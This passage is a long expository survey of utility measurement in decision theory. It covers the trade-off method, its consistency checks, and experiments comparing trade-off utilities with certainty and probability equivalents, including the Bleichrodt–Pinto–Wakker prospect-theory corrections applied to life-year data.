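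The trade-off method also works when an outcome is worth more to a person if one event happens than if another does. For example, the value of $100 to someone about to travel to Japan depends on the exchange rate, so if the exchange rate also decides a lottery, it affects both which prize the person wins and how much that prize is worth to them. The method still produces a sequence of outcomes equally spaced in utility for a given event, because the measured outcomes are always paired with that event. If repeating the measurement with another event gives a clearly different utility curve, then utility depends on the event, and no further questions can separate the person's probabilities from their utilities.

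### Checking the answers

An analyst who suspects errors can measure the same sequence with different gauge outcomes. Suppose the new outcome on tails is $36 in place of $9. The analyst offers x₁ on heads with $36 on tails, and asks what amount S on tails would make x₀ on heads equally good:

(x₁, p; $36) ~ (x₀, p; S).

Ana and Ben both say $64. The step from x₀ to x₁ is now worth as much as the step from $36 to $64 on tails, so the steps from x₁ to x₂ and from x₂ to x₃ should be too. The analyst therefore checks whether

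(x₂, p; $36) ~ (x₁, p; $64),

and so on up the sequence. Both of them pass. The analyst can also check two steps at once, work down from the top or let the measured outcomes depend on tails instead of heads.

These checks can detect both slips and violations of expected utility. Ben's faulty sequence began with $4, $13 and $34. If the analyst measures the step from $4 to $13 against a new pair of gauge outcomes, with $0 as the lower, Ben gives $1.37 as the upper. Both gauge outcomes now lie below the measured ones. With this pair, the step after $13 leads to $27 instead of $34, but $27 and $34 can't both be one equal step above $13. Ana's sequence from $4 continues with $16 and $36 whichever pair the analyst uses.

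*A Simple Tool for Qualitatively Testing … Savage's Subjective Expected Utility* (Köbberling and Wakker, 2004) turns the absence of such contradictions into an axiom. Suppose you find two bets on an election equally good. One pays $310 if candidate A wins and $0 if B wins, and the other pays $200 if A wins and $100 if B wins. You also find $520 if A wins and $0 if B wins as good as $400 if A wins and $100 if B wins. In both cases, getting more if A wins exactly makes up for getting $0 instead of $100 if B wins, so going from $200 to $310 is as great an improvement as going from $400 to $520.

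Suppose other questions, with a different event or different gauge outcomes, imply that going from $200 to $315 is as great an improvement as going from $400 to $520. Then $315 and $310 would have to be equally good, although you prefer more money to less. The trade-off consistency axiom rules this out. It requires that if two improvements are equally great, making any one of the four outcomes better must make the improvements unequal.

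Any expected-utility maximiser satisfies trade-off consistency, because the equal improvements are equal differences in utility. Köbberling and Wakker prove that the reverse holds under three mild conditions: the person has a complete and transitive ranking of the options, prefers more money to less, and does not change preferences abruptly when amounts change slightly. Someone who meets these conditions and satisfies trade-off consistency chooses as if they had a utility for every outcome and a probability for every event and maximised expected utility. The theorem derives these utilities and probabilities from the person's preferences instead of assuming them.

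The proof constructs the scale much as an analyst would, with increasingly fine standard sequences. Trade-off consistency guarantees that the finer sequences agree with the coarser ones. So if people who meet the three conditions violate expected utility in any way, some set of trade-off questions will reveal it.

The kind of contradiction shows which theory might fit instead. If contradictions appear only when the ranking of the outcomes changes, as with Ben's two sequences from $4, rank-dependent utility applies. If they also appear with a constant ranking, but only when an event brings a gain in one lottery and a loss in another, prospect theory applies. Köbberling and Wakker prove both results in *Preference Foundations for Nonexpected Utility* (2003). *Derivation of a cardinal utility through a weak trade-off consistency requirement* starts from a weaker form of the axiom and still derives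 a utility scale whose zero and unit can be chosen freely. Utility can therefore have a definite meaning even for people who don't follow expected utility.

Real answers contain some error, so the analyst has to decide how large a discrepancy counts as a violation. Köbberling and Wakker describe an informal experiment with even-chance lotteries in which people gave four steps upward from 10,000, once with gauge outcomes of 1,000 and 8,000 and once with gauge outcomes above the whole sequence. The two sequences did not differ significantly, and the discrepancies were smaller than those caused by rewording other questions. This result is encouraging for the trade-off method but is a weak test of expected utility, because someone with Ben's weights would also have passed. The measured outcomes were always the better ones in the first sequence and always the worse ones in the second, so the weights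 stayed constant within each.

### Earlier methods with two lotteries

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (1931), had already proposed measuring utility by comparing gambles. He needed an event that the person considers as likely as not, and whose occurrence doesn't matter to them in itself. To find one, he suggested offering a choice between two gambles. The first gives a better outcome if the event happens and a worse one if it doesn't, and the second swaps those outcomes. If the person is indifferent between the two gambles, the event can serve as an even chance.

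With such an event, a single indifference reveals an equal difference in utility. If (α, ½; δ) is as good as (β, ½; γ), then

½·U(α) + ½·U(δ) = ½·U(β) + ½·U(γ).

As MacBride and Marion (2023), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, show, the common factor drops out and

U(α) − U(β) = U(γ) − U(δ).

Ramsey thus needs one question where the trade-off method needs two, but he has to assume that both halves of an even chance count equally. Ben passes Ramsey's test, because he doesn't mind whether the prize is on heads or tails. Yet he gives the better outcome a weight of 0.42 and the worse one 0.58. Suppose the analyst asks what amount z makes a coin toss between z and $100 as good as one between $196 and $144. Ana says $256, which is indeed as far above $196 in utility as $144 is above $100. Ben's answer satisfies

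0.42·(√z − 14) = 0.58·(12 − 10),

which gives $281. The analyst would conclude that Ben's utility curve is flatter at high amounts than it really is, and would take him to be more averse to risk. His two weights don't cancel because the question compares a difference between better outcomes with a difference between worse ones. The trade-off method compares two differences between better outcomes, each measured against the same gauge outcomes.

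Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility and Subjective Probability*, put Ramsey's proposal into practice. They hired 19 male students for odd jobs and persuaded them to gamble with their $2 wages instead. The experimenters needed an even chance, but most subjects preferred either heads or tails when betting on a coin. They eventually had dice made with one nonsense syllable, such as ZOJ, on three faces and another, such as ZEJ, on the other three. Every subject accepted these as even chances, to within a cent.

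Davidson and colleagues started from a loss of 4 cents and a gain of 6 cents, to which they assigned utilities of −1 and 1. From each subject's choices they then found four more amounts, with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5. If the six amounts are equally spaced in utility, the subject must also be indifferent between certain other gambles. For example, an even chance of the outcomes with utilities 1 and −5 must be as good as an even chance of those with −1 and −3, because both pairs add up to −4. Fifteen of the 19 subjects passed these checks.

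The first question Davidson and colleagues asked still contained a sure outcome, the loss of 4 cents, so a taste for gambling could distort the answer and every later result that depended on it. For a third of the subjects, later answers suggested such a distortion, and the researchers repeated the measurement with a slightly different amount. Their checks were also approximate, because they could only place each amount between two bounds, which for the largest gain were 4 to 13 cents apart. They could therefore have missed a moderate difference between the weights of the better and worse outcomes.

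McCord and de Neufville's lottery-equivalent method still uses the stated probabilities to calculate utilities. If a person finds a chance q of $1,600 as good as an even chance of $400, the analyst takes U($400)/U($1,600) to be q/0.5. If the person weights probabilities, the correct ratio is w(q)/w(0.5), which the analyst doesn't know. Wakker and Deneffe judge that the method reduces the distortion without removing it, but whether it reduces the distortion at all depends on the weights. With the weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, Ben would ask for about a 13 percent chance of $1,600. On a scale where $1,600 has a utility of 1, the analyst would then give $400 a utility of 0.26, when the true value is 0.50. If the analyst had offered him a sure $400 instead, weighting alone would have led to a utility of about 0.65, which is closer to the true value.

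The error would be smaller for someone whose weights are nearly proportional to the stated probabilities over the relevant range. Lottery equivalents also avoid chaining, whereas in a standard sequence an error in x₁ carries over to every later outcome.

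## Do trade-off utilities agree with other measurements?

Researchers can't observe a person's true utilities directly, so they check the trade-off method by comparing its results with those of other methods. Agreement isn't always a good sign, because if probability weighting biases certainty equivalents, trade-off utilities should differ from those an analyst derives from certainty equivalents by assuming expected utility. They should match utilities from measurements that weighting doesn't affect or that the analyst has corrected for it.

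### Life years and money in 1996

Wakker and Deneffe asked 54 economics doctoral students, psychology undergraduates and medical residents to imagine that they had one of two diseases with the same symptoms and had to choose immediately between two operations. Patients with disease 1 would live 5 years after the common operation and 2 years after the new one. Patients with disease 2 would live 6 years after the common operation, and participants said how many years after the new one would make the two operations equally good overall. That answer replaced the 6 in the next question, and so on for four steps. Most participants asked how likely each disease was. They learned only that about 66 percent of older people with these symptoms had disease 1, and that the figure was probably lower for people their age.

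The certainty equivalence questions came next, using even chances and covering the range from 6 years to the participant's last answer. Twenty people then answered probability equivalence questions about the outcomes in their own sequences. Wakker and Deneffe excluded nine people who could not answer, left gaps or preferred fewer years to more, and four for whom no length of life was long enough in the last question. The average standard sequence for the remaining 41 was 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years.

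| Utility under expected utility | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off outcome (years) | 11.3 | 17.0 | 23.1 |
| Certainty equivalent (years) | 10.1 | 15.2 | 21.4 |
| Stated probability for the trade-off outcome | 0.535 | 0.698 | 0.875 |

The steps in the sequence lengthen from 5.3 to 8.4 years, so later years are worth somewhat less than earlier ones. If people followed expected utility, their certainty equivalents would equal the trade-off outcomes, but the certainty equivalents were 1.2 to 1.8 years lower, and all three differences were statistically significant. Under expected utility, the stated probabilities would have been 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Fourteen of the 20 people gave higher probabilities on all three questions, and nobody was at or below the prediction on all three.

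Wakker and Deneffe suggest that the attraction of a sure outcome biased both conventional methods, and that answering in probabilities made people pay extra attention to the risk. Probability weighting alone can't explain the first stated probability. With Tversky and Kahneman's median weights for gains, someone who gives 11.3 years a utility of 0.25 would ask for only an 18 percent chance of the best outcome. If that person also treats the 11.3 years as a reference point and has a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25, the answer rises to 42 percent, closer to the observed 53.5 percent. But the same calculation gives 79 and 95 percent for the other two questions, where the participants averaged about 70 and 88, so the standard parameters predict the direction of the bias but not how it varies across the questions.

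The second experiment, on money, began with 14 finance researchers in Mannheim and 28 economics students in Maastricht. They compared foreign investments whose returns depended on an election. The sequence started at 100,000 marks or guilders, around $60,000, and the gauge outcomes were 10,000 and 80,000. Wakker and Deneffe excluded six of the 42 people, leaving 36. To compare the experiments, they expressed each answer as a fraction of the distance from the start to the end of that person's sequence. A straight utility curve would give 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

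| Utility under expected utility | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years, trade-off | 0.227 | 0.458 | 0.695 |
| Life years, certainty equivalence | 0.177 | 0.392 | 0.630 |
| Money, trade-off | 0.238 | 0.475 | 0.730 |
| Money, certainty equivalence | 0.216 | 0.462 | 0.697 |

For money, the two methods did not differ significantly. Certainty equivalents were all below the trade-off outcomes for ten people and all above them for nine. The stated probabilities averaged 0.358, 0.563 and 0.793, still significantly higher than predicted but closer to the predictions than those for life years.

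Under both conventional methods, people were significantly more cautious about life years than about money. An analyst who relied on expected utility would conclude that utility is more sharply curved for life years than for money. But the utility curves measured by the trade-off method did not differ significantly between the two. Wakker and Deneffe therefore conclude that the two utilities have a similar shape, and that people are more cautious about life years because they depart further from expected utility when years are at stake.

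This reading is plausible, but it depends on two null results from small samples. For money, the methods differed by 0.01 to 0.03, but given the sampling error, the true gap could be as large as the 0.05 to 0.07 found for life years. The outcomes were also imaginary. Everyone answered the trade-off questions first because the later questions used the results, so practice, fatigue or memory could have contributed to the differences between methods.

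Sixteen participants gave steps of equal size, as someone with a straight utility curve would, but some of them may have followed a simple rule. The individual answers that Wakker and Deneffe published show that all seven of them in the money experiment added exactly 70,000 each time, and five of the nine in the other experiment added exactly 3 years. Each amount is the difference between the gauge outcomes in that experiment. These twelve may have valued each unit equally and thought the two events equally likely, or they may just have matched the loss on one side with the same gain on the other.

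The methods also agree less about individuals than the averages suggest. One Maastricht student's trade-off answers gave 500,000 guilders a utility of 0.25, while the same student's certainty equivalents gave 350,000 guilders a utility of 0.75. Both methods estimate where in a person's range of outcomes utility reaches 0.50. Across participants, the correlation between the two estimates, calculated from the published answers, is 0.12 for life years and −0.12 for money, and neither differs significantly from zero. Differences in probability weighting and errors in the answers would both weaken the correlation, but the data can't separate their effects.

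### Strength of preference

Researchers can find equal differences in utility more directly, without lotteries, by asking people which improvements they consider equally great. Many nineteenth-century economists thought people could judge utility this way. After Vilfredo Pareto showed in 1906 that a ranking of options was enough to explain market behavior, most economists stopped using such judgements. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived an interval scale from choices between lotteries, but the usual view was that it applied only to risk.

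Under expected utility, researchers had a reason to separate the utility inferred from risky choices from the utility people judge directly. Someone may dislike gambling and still value a second $1,000 as much as the first. Expected utility attributes the dislike to a curved utility function, which contradicts the person's direct judgement. Once probability weighting and loss aversion account for the dislike, a linear utility function might fit both the choices and the judgement.

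Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007) tested this possibility in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*. They interviewed 50 economics students near Paris, one at a time, and dropped three who gave erratic answers. The trade-off questions used a one-third chance of the better outcome, gauge outcomes of 1,000 and 2,000 francs, and a starting amount of 5,000 francs, or about $850. A computer program narrowed down each answer through a series of choices.

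In the direct questions, students started with the first step of their own sequence. Someone whose sequence ran from 5,000 to 8,000 francs would say what amount was as great an improvement on 8,000 as 8,000 was on 5,000. The average amounts in francs were:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | 5,000 | 8,048 | 11,002 | 14,244 | 18,023 | 22,165 | 26,810 |
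| Direct judgement | 5,000 | 8,048 | 11,482 | 15,076 | 19,268 | 24,210 | 30,161 |

The directly judged amounts were 4 to 12 percent higher, but none of the differences was significant. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that the first step served as an anchor and seemed larger than it was. This would raise all the later amounts but have little effect on the curve's shape. The fitted curves for the two methods also did not differ significantly.

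Abdellaoui and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for the agreement they found. In a trade-off question, the improvement from one amount to the next has to make up for a fixed loss, so people may already be comparing strengths of preference. But if the two tasks call for the same kind of thinking, they can also produce the same errors. For example, students could have used one rule of thumb for both.

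To test for this, Abdellaoui and colleagues also asked the last 34 students for certainty equivalents, which have a different format. People on average hardly distort a probability of one third, so expected utility and prospect theory should give the same utility curve from one-third chances. The utilities from these one-third certainty equivalents agreed with the trade-off utilities. The two theories give different curves from two-thirds chances, because people give that probability an average weight of about 0.51, according to earlier studies.

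On average, the students valued a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the last amount in their sequence and a one-third chance of the first amount at 13,329 francs. Expected utility gives that sum a utility of 0.67, but in the trade-off sequence, the amount with a utility of 0.67 was 18,023 francs. If the two-thirds chance is given a weight of 0.51 instead, the utility of 13,329 francs is 0.51. This is close to the trade-off result, in which 14,244 francs had a utility of 0.50.

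The power functions fitted to each student's answers show the same pattern. The median exponent was 0.77 for the trade-off method, 0.64 for the direct judgements and 0.88 for certainty equivalents with a one-third chance. For certainty equivalents with a two-thirds chance, it was −0.33 under expected utility, which gives a curve that bends more sharply than a logarithm, and 0.77 after the correction for probability weighting.

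This agreement is better evidence for the trade-off method than the match with direct judgements, because the correction used a weight from earlier research, which Abdellaoui and colleagues could not choose to make the curves agree. But they used the same weight for every student, and the conclusion applies only to group averages. The paper doesn't report its analyses of individuals, which gave no significant results. The students received a flat payment, so their choices were hypothetical. Abdellaoui and colleagues considered this unavoidable because utility is almost linear for small sums and they could not afford to pay out large ones.

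### Risk and time

A person with a single utility scale should also use it in decisions about when to receive money. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?*, measured utility under risk and over time without direct judgements. They analyzed answers from 65 students in Rotterdam and 50 in Paris. The Rotterdam questions were hypothetical, with amounts of up to €1,000. In Paris, where amounts went up to €200, each student had a 1 in 20 chance of playing one of the questions about gains for real.

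The researchers did not use trade-off questions. For risk, they asked for certainty equivalents. For time, they asked what amount G, paid now, was as good as y now and x later. If δ is the weight of the delayed payment, then

U(G) = U(y) + δ·U(x).

The delay was always one year in Rotterdam and six months in Paris, so δ stayed constant while the amounts varied. The researchers could therefore estimate δ together with the utility curve. They treated the weight of a fixed probability the same way, as in the 2008 study of certainty equivalents.

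For gains, the utility curve was clearly curved under risk but almost straight over time. On a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for the largest amount, half the largest amount had a utility of about 0.61 under risk in Rotterdam and 0.69 in Paris. Over time, it was about 0.50 in both cities. For losses, risk and time gave different curves in Rotterdam but not in Paris. The average loss aversion coefficient was also higher for risk than for time, at 1.99 against 1.45 in Rotterdam and 1.44 against 1.15 in Paris. People whose utility was more curved under risk did not tend to have more curved utility over time. The correlations for gains were not significant (0.14 and −0.04).

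Abdellaoui and colleagues conclude that utility depends on context and advise against applying utility measured in one context to another. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, had already reported evidence that the two differ, apparently because people like certainty for its own sake.

The 2013 curves may reflect more than how much people value money. The Paris curve bends more over €200 than the Rotterdam curve does over €1,000, although diminishing value should matter less over small amounts. Loss aversion in Paris also changed with the probability and with whether the gain or the loss came later, which the researchers' model doesn't allow. Students who planned to save or borrow, rather than spend the money when they received it, might also have compared total sums, which would make the utility curve over time look straight. But only a few students'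 answers matched a simple addition of the payments, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

Cheung (2020), in *Eliciting utility curvature in time preference*, points out that the two sets of questions were not fully comparable. Students in Rotterdam valued an even chance of €600 or €200 at about €375 on average, which is between the two amounts. They valued receiving both €100 now and €300 in a year at about €355, which is more than either amount. The two sets of questions therefore tested the curve over different ranges of money.

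Cheung gave 122 students in Sydney paid choices about risk and about time, using the same amounts in both tasks. One option paired $17 with $20, and the other paired $1 with $38. In the risk task, the two amounts were the possible prizes of a lottery, and the probability varied. In the time task, they were payments on two dates, and the delay varied. Someone whose utility curve flattens as money increases will tend to prefer the more even pair in both tasks. Cheung also used other pairs in the time task to separate this curvature from impatience.

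Cheung estimated that the utility of money grew as x^0.45 in choices under risk, assuming expected utility, and as x^0.98 in choices over time. When he allowed for probability weighting, the exponent for risk rose to 0.79, so much of the apparent difference between risk and time came from assuming expected utility. A difference remained, but the estimate of 0.79 was imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.10. As in the 2013 experiments, the curves for risk and time were not significantly correlated across individuals.

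The remaining difference also depends on how people combine payments on different dates. The usual model applies the utility curve to each payment separately. Cheung tried another model that applies the curve to the running total, so that a later payment counts for the utility it adds to the money already received. This model fitted the time choices better and gave an exponent of 0.77, close to the 0.79 for risk.

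### Does a person have one utility scale?

Two measurements conflict only if both determine how far apart the outcomes are in utility. Chung, Glimcher and Tymula (2019) compared people's choices between bundles of goods with their choices under risk and found the two utility functions inconsistent. Wakker (2022), in *Transforming Ordinal Riskless Utility into Cardinal Risky Utility*, replied that one function can fit both if the choices between goods reveal only a ranking, because the function for goods can then be transformed to match the one for risk without changing that ranking. This reply doesn't work for strength-of-preference judgements or the time experiments, where researchers also measured the spacing between outcomes.

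There is fairly good evidence that, on average, a single utility scale fits choices under risk. Different questions give different utility curves when analyzed with expected utility, but in the 2007 data the curves agree when analyzed with prospect theory. Whether utility measured from risky choices also matches utility measured from choices over time depends on which model of time preference is right.

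It is harder to say whether each person has a single utility scale, because none of these studies found agreement at the individual level. The lack of correlation between utilities for risk and time may suggest separate scales, but the trade-off and certainty equivalence answers from 1996 were just as weakly related, even though both concerned risk and the same outcomes. A low correlation could therefore mean that people have several scales, or only that a few answers per person are too noisy to measure one.

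Analysts often measure utility in one context and apply it in another, so they need a way to proceed before this question is settled. Health researchers, for example, use standard gamble utilities to value courses of illness that last for years. For decisions that involve both risk and time, Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest first using a utility function for risk to replace each lottery with a sure amount, then using a separate one for time to convert the delayed amounts into present ones.

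## How do the Bleichrodt–Pinto–Wakker corrections work?

The trade-off method requires new questions, so researchers can't apply it to standard gamble answers they already have. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker keep the familiar questions and use the formulas of prospect theory to compute utilities from the answers. Analysts rarely know a respondent's own probability weights and loss aversion, so Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker use typical values, the medians that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992.

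Wakker and Anne Stiggelbout had already used rank-dependent utility in 1995 to correct the standard gamble for probability weighting. The 2001 formulas correct for loss aversion as well.

The analyst then puts the corrected utilities into an ordinary expected-utility calculation, with the stated probabilities and no loss aversion. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, points out that this makes sense only if utility stands for the same thing in prospect theory and expected utility theory. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker take utility in both theories to measure what a client values, and they aim to "better represent the interests of the client".

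### From a stated probability to a utility

Suppose a person finds a sure outcome x as good as (X, p; r) and takes x as the reference point. Winning is then a gain of U(X) − U(x), and losing is a loss of U(x) − U(r). The sure option brings neither, so the person is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w⁺(p)·[U(X) − U(x)] = λ·w⁻(1 − p)·[U(x) − U(r)].

If the analyst sets U(r) to 0 and U(X) to 1 and writes u for U(x), this becomes

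w⁺(p)·(1 − u) = λ·w⁻(1 − p)·u,

and solving for u gives the corrected utility:

u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)].

With no probability weighting and λ = 1, the denominator is p + (1 − p) = 1, so the formula reduces to the usual u = p. With the 1992 medians, a stated probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.421 for gains and 0.454 for losses. The corrected utility is then 0.421/(0.421 + 2.25 × 0.454), or 0.29.

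Corrections of this size can reverse a recommendation. Suppose the operation for the patient with chronic pain has an 85 percent chance of success. If the patient requires a 90 percent chance in the standard gamble, an analyst who assumes expected utility sets the utility of living with the pain at 0.90 and advises against surgery. The correction lowers that utility to 0.65, so the same analyst would recommend surgery. It also raises the value of a cure from 0.10 to 0.35.

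The patient's answer implied that an 85 percent chance was not good enough. An analyst who uses the correction overrides that answer, assuming that much of the patient's caution came from loss aversion and probability weighting rather than from the value of living with the pain.

### The formulas for certainty equivalents

For certainty equivalents, the reference point should be one of the lottery's two outcomes. If it is the worst one, the person sees only gains, and the utility of the certainty equivalent is

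u = w⁺(p).

If it is the best one, the person sees only losses. Loss aversion cancels, which leaves

u = 1 − w⁻(1 − p).

Under expected utility, Ben's certainty equivalent gave a utility of 0.50 for $71, and his probability equivalent gave 0.70. The new formulas correct both to 0.42, the true value, because Ben's parameters exactly match the 1992 medians.

Someone answering a probability equivalence question need not take the sure outcome as the reference point. van Osch (2007), in *The construction of health state utilities*, sets out all three possibilities for the standard gamble. If the person starts from death and sees only gains, or from full health and sees only losses, the formulas are the same as the two for certainty equivalents. With the 1992 medians, the choice matters a good deal:

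| Stated probability | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point: sure outcome | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Reference point: worst outcome | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Reference point: best outcome | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

A stated 0.80 could correspond to a utility of 0.51, 0.61 or 0.74, depending on the formula. Van Osch prefers the formula that takes the sure outcome as the reference point. She argues that this outcome stays fixed, that her instructions asked respondents to imagine the health state as their present condition, and that immediate death is too remote from people's actual situation to serve as a starting point. The last argument is hard to reconcile with the certainty equivalence formula, because the 2001 experiment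 suggested that people answering certainty equivalence questions did start from death.

The top row also shows how sensitive the correction is near certainty. Answers of 0.95 and 0.99 differ by 0.04, but the corrected utilities differ by 0.15. People often give such answers about mild conditions. They can easily be off by a few percentage points, and the correction magnifies the error.

### The experiment on life years

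Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker tested the formulas on questions about length of life. They analysed the answers of 48 people, leaving out two others who had refused to make any trade-offs. Each person gave a standard sequence of six steps starting at 0 years, along with five certainty equivalents and five probability equivalents. Half answered the certainty equivalence questions before the probability equivalence questions, and the other half did the reverse.

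The answers are published without the questions, but the replies of participant 44, whom Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker left out of the analysis, make the design clear. This person gave certainty equivalents of 4, 10, 20, 30 and 36 years for probabilities of 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90, which are exactly the average lengths of life in a lottery between 40 years and immediate death. The same person's probability equivalents were 0.12, 0.25, 0.37, 0.62 and 0.87. Someone who goes by averages would give these answers, cut to two decimals, for the same lottery if the sure outcomes were 5, 10, 15, 25 and 35 years.

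On that reading, probability equivalence directly measures the utility of five lengths of life, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for 40 years. Drawing straight lines between a person's certainty equivalents gives utilities for the same five lengths. The averages over the 48 people, calculated from their published answers, are:

| Years of life | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability equivalence, expected utility | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
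| Certainty equivalence, expected utility | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Gap | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Probability equivalence, corrected | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Certainty equivalence, corrected | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Gap | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

Under expected utility, probability equivalence gives higher utilities than certainty equivalence at every length of life, as it did in Hershey and Schoemaker's work with money. The gap is widest for short lives and nearly gone by 35 years. After the correction, no gap is larger than 0.04, and neither method is consistently higher. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker likewise report that their proposal removed the discrepancy between the two methods.

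The same change appears when we count people instead of averaging. For 10 years of life, 34 of the 48 people had a higher utility from probability equivalence, 11 had a lower one and 3 had the same. After the correction, 24 had a higher utility and 24 a lower one. For 5 years, 38 had a higher utility, 5 a lower one and 5 the same before the correction, compared with 27 higher and 21 lower after it.

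This is a demanding test in one respect, because the weights and the loss aversion coefficient came from choices about money and were not adjusted to fit these answers about life and death. The corrections could easily have removed too little or too much of the gap.

Both parts of the correction are necessary. If the analyst corrects only for probability weighting, as in the 1995 proposal, and uses the median answers, 5 years of life has a utility of 0.36 by probability equivalence but 0.21 by certainty equivalence. For 10 years the figures are 0.47 and 0.36. Loss aversion has to account for the remaining difference. The values of the loss aversion coefficient λ that would make the median answers agree exactly are 2.5, 2.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 2.4 for the five lengths of life. Bleichrodt and colleagues mention in their 2005 paper that the 2001 study found a coefficient comparable to Tversky and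 Kahneman's 2.25.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker had more room for adjustment in choosing the reference point for certainty equivalents, because they relied on the data to suggest whether people start from death or from 40 years of life. Starting from death produces the close agreement in the table. If people had started from 40 years, the median certainty equivalents would give 15 years a corrected utility of 0.61, against 0.42 from probability equivalence. An analyst who had picked the wrong reference point in advance would have reversed the gap between the two methods instead of closing it.

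### Comparison with the trade-off answers

Two corrected measurements could agree and both be wrong. The standard sequences offer a separate check, because they don't depend on the 1992 medians.

The median standard sequence was 0, 2, 5, 8, 12, 16.5 and 23 years. It stops well short of 40, so its utilities aren't on the same scale as the others, but we can compare ratios. For each method, the table gives the utility of a shorter life as a share of the utility of 23 years, based on the median answers:

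| Years of life | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off method | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Certainty equivalence, expected utility | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Certainty equivalence, corrected | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Probability equivalence, expected utility | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Probability equivalence, corrected | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The corrected certainty equivalents match the trade-off results almost perfectly. Before the correction, they put the utility of 5 years of life at only about half the trade-off value. The correction also brings the probability-equivalence utilities closer to the trade-off results at 5 and 10 years, but at 15 years it overshoots and leaves the utility further away than before.

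The trade-off curve bends more than the curve from certainty equivalents under expected utility, although analysts often expect the opposite because probability weighting tends to make people look cautious. At low probabilities, people give too much weight to the chance of a long life, which makes a short life look less valuable by comparison. The median person considered 4 years as good as a 10 percent chance of 40. Expected utility gives those 4 years a utility of 0.10, and the correction raises it to 0.19.

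### Two participants

The correction mostly works as it should for Participant 25. Their stated probabilities for the five lengths of life were 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.9999, and their certainty equivalents were 4, 8, 12, 18 and 25 years.

| Years of life | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability equivalence, expected utility | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.9999 |
| Certainty equivalence, expected utility | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
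| Probability equivalence, corrected | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.996 |
| Certainty equivalence, corrected | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

At 5 years the gap shrinks from 0.36 to 0.08, and at 15 years from 0.18 to 0.02. At 25 years it stays at about 0.05. At 35 years it grows from 0.03 to 0.09, because this person would take hardly any risk to extend 35 years to 40, and no plausible weighting function turns a probability of 0.9999 into a utility much below 1. Perhaps the participant refused any gamble on immediate death when 35 years were certain, rather than judging 35 years to be nearly as good as 40.

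This participant's standard sequence was 0, 4, 8, 13, 19, 24 and 30 years, which implies that 10 years of life are worth 46 percent as much as 25 years. The correction lowered the estimate based on stated probabilities from 74 to 55 percent, much closer to the 46 percent from the standard sequence. It raised the estimate based on certainty equivalents from 42 to 50 percent, which is about as far from 46 percent as before.

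Participant 3 didn't need correcting. This person's standard sequence was 0, 7, 13, 20, 28, 35 and 45 years, which is long enough to put the trade-off utilities on the same scale as the others:

| Years of life | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off method | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Certainty equivalence, expected utility | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Probability equivalence, expected utility | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
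| Certainty equivalence, corrected | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Probability equivalence, corrected | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Under expected utility, the three methods agree to within 0.08 everywhere for Participant 3. The correction breaks this agreement, lowering the utility of 25 years from 0.60 to 0.35 under one method and from 0.68 to 0.52 under the other, although the trade-off answers support the original figures. Participant 3 may have calculated averages instead of consulting any preference, in which case we learn little from the agreement about how this person values life. Even then, an analyst would have no reason to assume typical loss aversion here.

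The corrections reduce the average absolute difference between the two conventional methods' utilities for 10 years of life from 0.24 to 0.12 across all 48 people, though the difference grows for 13 of them. Part of the drop is automatic, because the formulas compress the middle of the scale and so bring any two utilities there closer together.

### The case for typical values

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker intend the correction for analysts who can't go back to the client to resolve inconsistencies, such as a survey researcher with a file of anonymous answers.

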